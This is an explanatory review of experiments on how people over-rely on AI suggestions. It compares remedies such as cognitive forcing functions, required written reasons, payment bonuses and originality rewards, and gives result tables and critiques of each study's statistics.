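These results are evidence against the idea that people generally treat AI as an authority. But trusting a commenter is different from following an adviser, and Glickman and Sharot found that people judging faces deferred more to answers they thought an AI had produced. People may defer to whichever source they think is better at the task, and they may expect a computer to be precise about facial expressions but not about arguments over the news.

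### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) added three of what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions to a simulated AI adviser. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a quick judgment. Depending on the version, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then revise.

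The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with a similar flavor. The adviser identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. The designs also included working alone and seeing the suggestion with an explanation immediately. Each participant used two of the designs. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

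| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Lack of skill can't explain most of the errors people made when the suggestion was wrong, because people working alone got about half of the same meals right. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that people had followed the adviser partly because they weren't thinking about each case.

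But overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the adviser was right, which offset most of what they gained when it was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the adviser slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the adviser was wrong, possibly because they followed it more readily, whatever the design.

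Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the adviser was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that gave both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others. But the gains in picking the ingredient to remove were similar, at 21 and 17 points, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is weak.

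Later tests have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had prepared for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

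People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who considered a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions appeared to make people less accurate than the control group, and people appeared to do better on the tasks with errors. Both patterns are the reverse of the unadjusted results, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether either exercise is better than none. Participants rated the question about a failed step as more helpful, although it worked less well, so user ratings may be a poor guide to which designs to adopt.

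*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs again failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Violence is hard to predict, so thinking longer may have done little to improve their judgments. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing increased automation bias.

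### Requiring a written reason

Another way to make people think is to ask them to explain each decision. Tao and colleagues tried this in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a study using educational data. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, then suggested eight revisions to each proposal. The researchers had instructed it to make four of them sound and to include four with particular flaws:

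- a made-up or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal

The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to do the same and also write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
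| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could easily be chance, but the fall for flawed ones was significant for each of the four types.

A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions, reject all or accept some, to mimic commercial tools that let users accept a whole list at once. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could select only one suggestion. Only the initial choice between all, none and some is usable, so the group's results don't show how well students told sound suggestions from flawed ones. About 32% chose to accept everything, almost the same as the 31% among students who decided on each suggestion separately, so having to click on each one seems to have made little difference by itself.

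### Why accepting less is not enough

Across all eight suggestions, requiring reasons lowered acceptance from 73% to about 64% and raised the share of right decisions from 58% to about 73%. Decisions improved because students became more selective. If acceptance had fallen equally for sound and flawed suggestions, students would have lost as many sound revisions as they avoided flawed ones, and the share of right decisions would have stayed at 58%.

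Rejecting suggestions indiscriminately would do more harm outside an experiment. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed, people would reject nine sound suggestions for every flawed one.

The benefit probably came from extra thought, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who had to give reasons took a median of about five minutes to decide, while the others took two. Being asked for reasons may also have hinted that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion explains the whole result, because students who were asked for reasons did not reject more of the sound suggestions. But suspicion could also have made them read more closely, which would have produced the same pattern.

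Many of the reasons were shallow. Students often accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding". Of those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their hypothesis or contradicted it. Those 18 were right to reject it, but they might have accepted a made-up theory that supported their view. The researchers didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better. The activity was also ungraded, so students had little reason to put much work into their explanations.

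### Paying people to answer for themselves

People may accept a suggestion because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule for when a self-interested person accepts an AI's answer:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Here, effort is the work of reaching an answer, reward is what the person earns for being right, and penalty is what they lose for being wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time, earns six points for a correct answer, loses four for an incorrect one and spends one point's worth of effort on each answer. The last term is 1 / (6 + 4), or 0.1. This reviewer would do just as well by accepting the answers of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. Their employer would get worse decisions, even though the reviewer had judged the AI's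 accuracy correctly and acted rationally.

The researchers tested the idea on 180 people, split into three groups of 60, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, but their bonus for doing so was 6 pence and applied only to pictures where the AI was less confident.

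| Payment | AI's answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on any picture | 13% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was less confident | 20% | 65.3% |

The bonuses strongly affected acceptance but barely affected accuracy. The differences in accuracy were only about 0.1 standard deviations, yet Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test of an effect that small would give a p-value of around 0.6.

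Some people apparently collected the bonus by choosing to solve the picture themselves and then submitting the AI's answer. The rate of such matches was 45% when the bonus applied to any picture and 17% when there was no bonus. Some of these people must have reached the same answer independently, but others admitted to submitting the AI's answer for the money. Counting how often people click "accept" can therefore badly understate how much they rely on a model.

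### Rewarding originality

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) promised some participants a bonus for being among the most original and others a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality. In the first experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of the people in each experiment had a chat assistant running on GPT-5 mini.

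Most people with the assistant asked it for a complete draft, and these first drafts were much more alike than texts people wrote alone. On one measure of the pitches, the quality group's first drafts were 0.173 points more similar to one another than unaided pitches were. Their final pitches were 0.117 points more similar, so 68% of the extra similarity remained. In the originality group, the extra similarity fell from 0.157 to 0.030 points, leaving 19%.

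The table gives the range across six measures, each of which uses a different method to turn text into numbers. The researchers also used a seventh measure, but it showed too little extra similarity to calculate every share.

| Extra sameness remaining in the final text | Reward for originality | Reward for technical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Product pitches | 15% to 31% | 42% to 68% |
| Short stories | −9% to 21% | 22% to 32% |

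A negative figure means the final stories were more varied than unaided ones. The results for stories are much less certain. On the measure from the example above, the shares were 20% and 32%, each with a margin of error of about 18 or 19 percentage points.

In the pitch experiment, the first AI drafts were similar to one another to about the same degree in both groups on most measures, so the difference in variety came mainly from what people did next. Measured by matching three-word sequences, the median writer took 67% of their pitch from the AI when rewarded for originality and 87% when rewarded for quality. The originality group used the assistant only slightly more, so most of their added variety probably came from their own editing. Their pitches scored somewhat lower for technical quality, but among pitches with the same score, theirs were still more varied.

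Both groups could earn a bonus, one for originality and the other for technical quality, so the result doesn't show that people accept AI text simply because nobody pays them to try harder. A polished draft may already be good enough for someone aiming at technical quality, but not for someone who needs to stand out. This fits early stopping, because the reward changed what counted as acceptable. The originality bonus may also have reminded people that AI drafts tend to be generic. Competition may have contributed too, since only the top quarter could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus.

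### What each remedy changed

The remedies acted at different points between reading a suggestion and producing a final answer, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Awareness | Effort | Acceptance | Accuracy or other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about slant or exaggeration | Probably raised | Not directly measured | No clear change for drafts | Opinions shifted about as much |
| Delay, request or first answer | Not measured | Forced | Fewer wrong suggestions | Better when the AI was wrong, unchanged overall |
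| Written reasons | Possibly raised | More time | Fewer flawed suggestions, no fewer sound ones | Better decisions, final text not assessed |
| Bonus for any independent answer | Not measured | Some pretended to work | Far lower | No clear change |
| Reward for originality | Possibly raised | More editing of pitches | Less AI text | More varied pitches, slightly lower technical quality |

Comparing the rows suggests that lack of effort explains the effect better than lack of awareness does. People warned of a general danger still had to find it in the text, and most of the remedies that changed what they accepted also gave them a reason to work on that text. But effort isn't the whole explanation, because students who had to justify their decisions still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions.

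Prior knowledge could explain some of the rest. Some students who spotted the made-up theory did so because they already knew about theories of learning. Requiring reasons may therefore be most helpful to students who know enough to judge a suggestion but wouldn't otherwise stop to do so. Tao and colleagues couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured what students knew beforehand.

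Designers can make checking easier instead of asking people to work harder. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Under the rule that Holstein and colleagues propose, easier checking would make effort less of a deterrent without paying anyone a bonus. A model-written critique that quotes a faulty line of code can make a reviewer's checking easier, although the reviewer still has to judge whether the complaint is right.
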